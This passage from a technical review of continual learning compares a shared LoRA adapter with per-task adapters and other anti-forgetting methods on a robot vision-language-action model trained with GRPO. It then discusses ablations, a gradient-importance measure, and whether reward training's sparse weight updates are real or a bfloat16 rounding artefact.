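For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W₀ has a million entries, while B and A together have only 64,000 at a rank of 32. The training method was GRPO, an on-policy policy gradient method that uses group averages, like Ward and colleagues' algorithm.

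This set-up allows a direct test of modules. In one version, all tasks shared a single adapter, with no protection against forgetting. In another, each task had its own adapter, active only for that task. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, over three runs. The last two columns average the three sets. Unseen tasks are similar tasks that the model did not train on.

| Method | Spatial set | Object set | Long tasks | Forgetting | Unseen tasks |
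|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared adapter | 81.2 | 93.2 | 89.8 | −0.4 | 56.4 |
| Separate adapter per task | 79.6 | 92.4 | 88.4 | 0.0 | 51.5 |
| EWC | 66.1 | 82.6 | 86.6 | 0.5 | 54.8 |
| Replay of expert demonstrations | 80.2 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 1.6 | 53.0 |
| Copying of old outputs | 73.4 | 89.1 | 87.6 | 2.1 | 54.9 |
| All tasks at once | 85.8 | 95.7 | 90.5 | – | 54.7 |

The shared adapter forgot almost nothing, so separate adapters had little forgetting to prevent. The shared adapter also scored 0.8 to 1.6 points higher on the trained tasks, but that lead is too small to be certain with three runs. Its advantage is clearer on unseen tasks, which have no adapter of their own. On these, the version with separate adapters falls back on the original model and can't use what it learned on other tasks. Each new adapter also started without the earlier ones' skills. A design that reuses old modules,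 as CompoNet does, might have avoided both disadvantages, but the experiments did not include one.

The result held across changes to the task order, camera position, lighting and robot position, and with two other models in other simulators. Forgetting stayed below two points in all these tests, and retention remained high in a sequence of 30 tasks. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) also finds that such models resist forgetting.

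The tasks were easy to combine, however. Within each set they shared much of the same movement, and none required the robot to respond to the same image and instruction in two different ways. The researchers also chose tasks that the model could already do some of the time, with initial success rates of 57%, 56% and 83%. These experiments therefore don't show that a shared adapter could learn a series of unfamiliar or conflicting skills. The written instruction also serves as a task label for every method.

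### What the shared adapter depends on

To find out why the shared adapter forgot so little, Hu and colleagues changed one ingredient at a time on the spatial set.

| Version | Final success | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Shared adapter, trained by reward | 81.2% | 0.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of reward | 29.9% | 78.7 |
| Network with 12 million parameters | 13.1% | 11.4 |
| All weights trained, no adapter | 7.3% | 40.9 |

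The second row agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' results. The last two rows show that on-policy training isn't enough by itself to retain skills. The small network's forgetting score understates the damage, because the formula doesn't count ability lost on a task before the network trains on it. The network started with a success rate of 66.8% and lost most of its ability on later tasks in this way.

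The comparison without an adapter is less conclusive because the researchers kept all the other settings the same, including the learning rate, and a rate that suits a small adapter may be too high for 7 billion weights. The final success rate was 7.3%, down from 56.9%, so the training may simply have become unstable.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the adapter helps by preventing a few layers from changing far more than the rest. A low rank doesn't seem to be the reason. With a rank of 512, the weight changes had nearly the same average effective rank as in full training (303 against 325), but forgetting was only 0.6 points.

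For the effect of model size, they measured how much the new task's gradient g falls on weights that matter to the pretrained skills:

E = Σ F_i g_i² / Σ g_i²

E is an average of EWC's importances, weighted by the squared gradient. If two weights have importances of 1 and 0.01 and gradients of 1 and 3, E is (1 + 0.09) / 10 = 0.11, which is low because most of the step falls on the unimportant weight. The large model had an average E of 0.02 and the small network 0.16. This fits the idea that a large model has room to learn without disturbing old skills, even though nothing assigns separate parts to separate tasks. But each network's importances are scaled by its largest one, so a single weight with an extreme importance could lower the large model's E.

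### Sparse updates are not confined updates

Reward training might also protect old skills by leaving most of a model's weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published language models before and after reward training and found that between 5% and about 30% of the weights had changed. Supervised fine-tuning had changed 85% to 94%. When the researchers repeated two training runs and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, the resulting models were almost identical to those from the first runs.

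Weights stayed unchanged mainly, again, because the training data was close to the model's own behaviour. In one case, supervised training on a model's own correct answers left about 91% of the weights unchanged, while a preference-based method trained on unfamiliar data left about 7% unchanged. A penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference.

Shenfeld and colleagues dispute the importance of this sparsity. The models stored their weights in bfloat16, a number format with low precision. The next number above 1 in this format is about 1.008, so a weight of 1 stays at 1 after an update of 0.001 because the result is rounded. When they repeated their training with more precise numbers, the models performed the same but the updates were no longer sparse. The unchanged weights may therefore show only that reward training makes small updates.

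Even if the sparsity is real, it doesn't confine learning to a module. Suppose two tasks use the same output, the sum of 100 weights of 0.01 each, which is 1. If the new task needs −1 and training lowers ten of the weights by 0.2 each, the other 90 stay the same, but the output on the old task also becomes −1. To protect the old task, the network would have to leave out the ten changes whenever that task returns, as a mask or a closed gate would.

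Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changed weights were spread over nearly every matrix in the network rather than separated in this way. No router switched them off for other inputs. The sets of weights changed by training on different data also overlapped. In one pair of runs, 67% of the weights that changed in one run had also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

By contrast, a separate LoRA adapter makes a dense update, because the product BA can change every entry of a weight matrix. But the robot uses the adapter for only one task, and switching it off restores the old output exactly, however many weights it changes.
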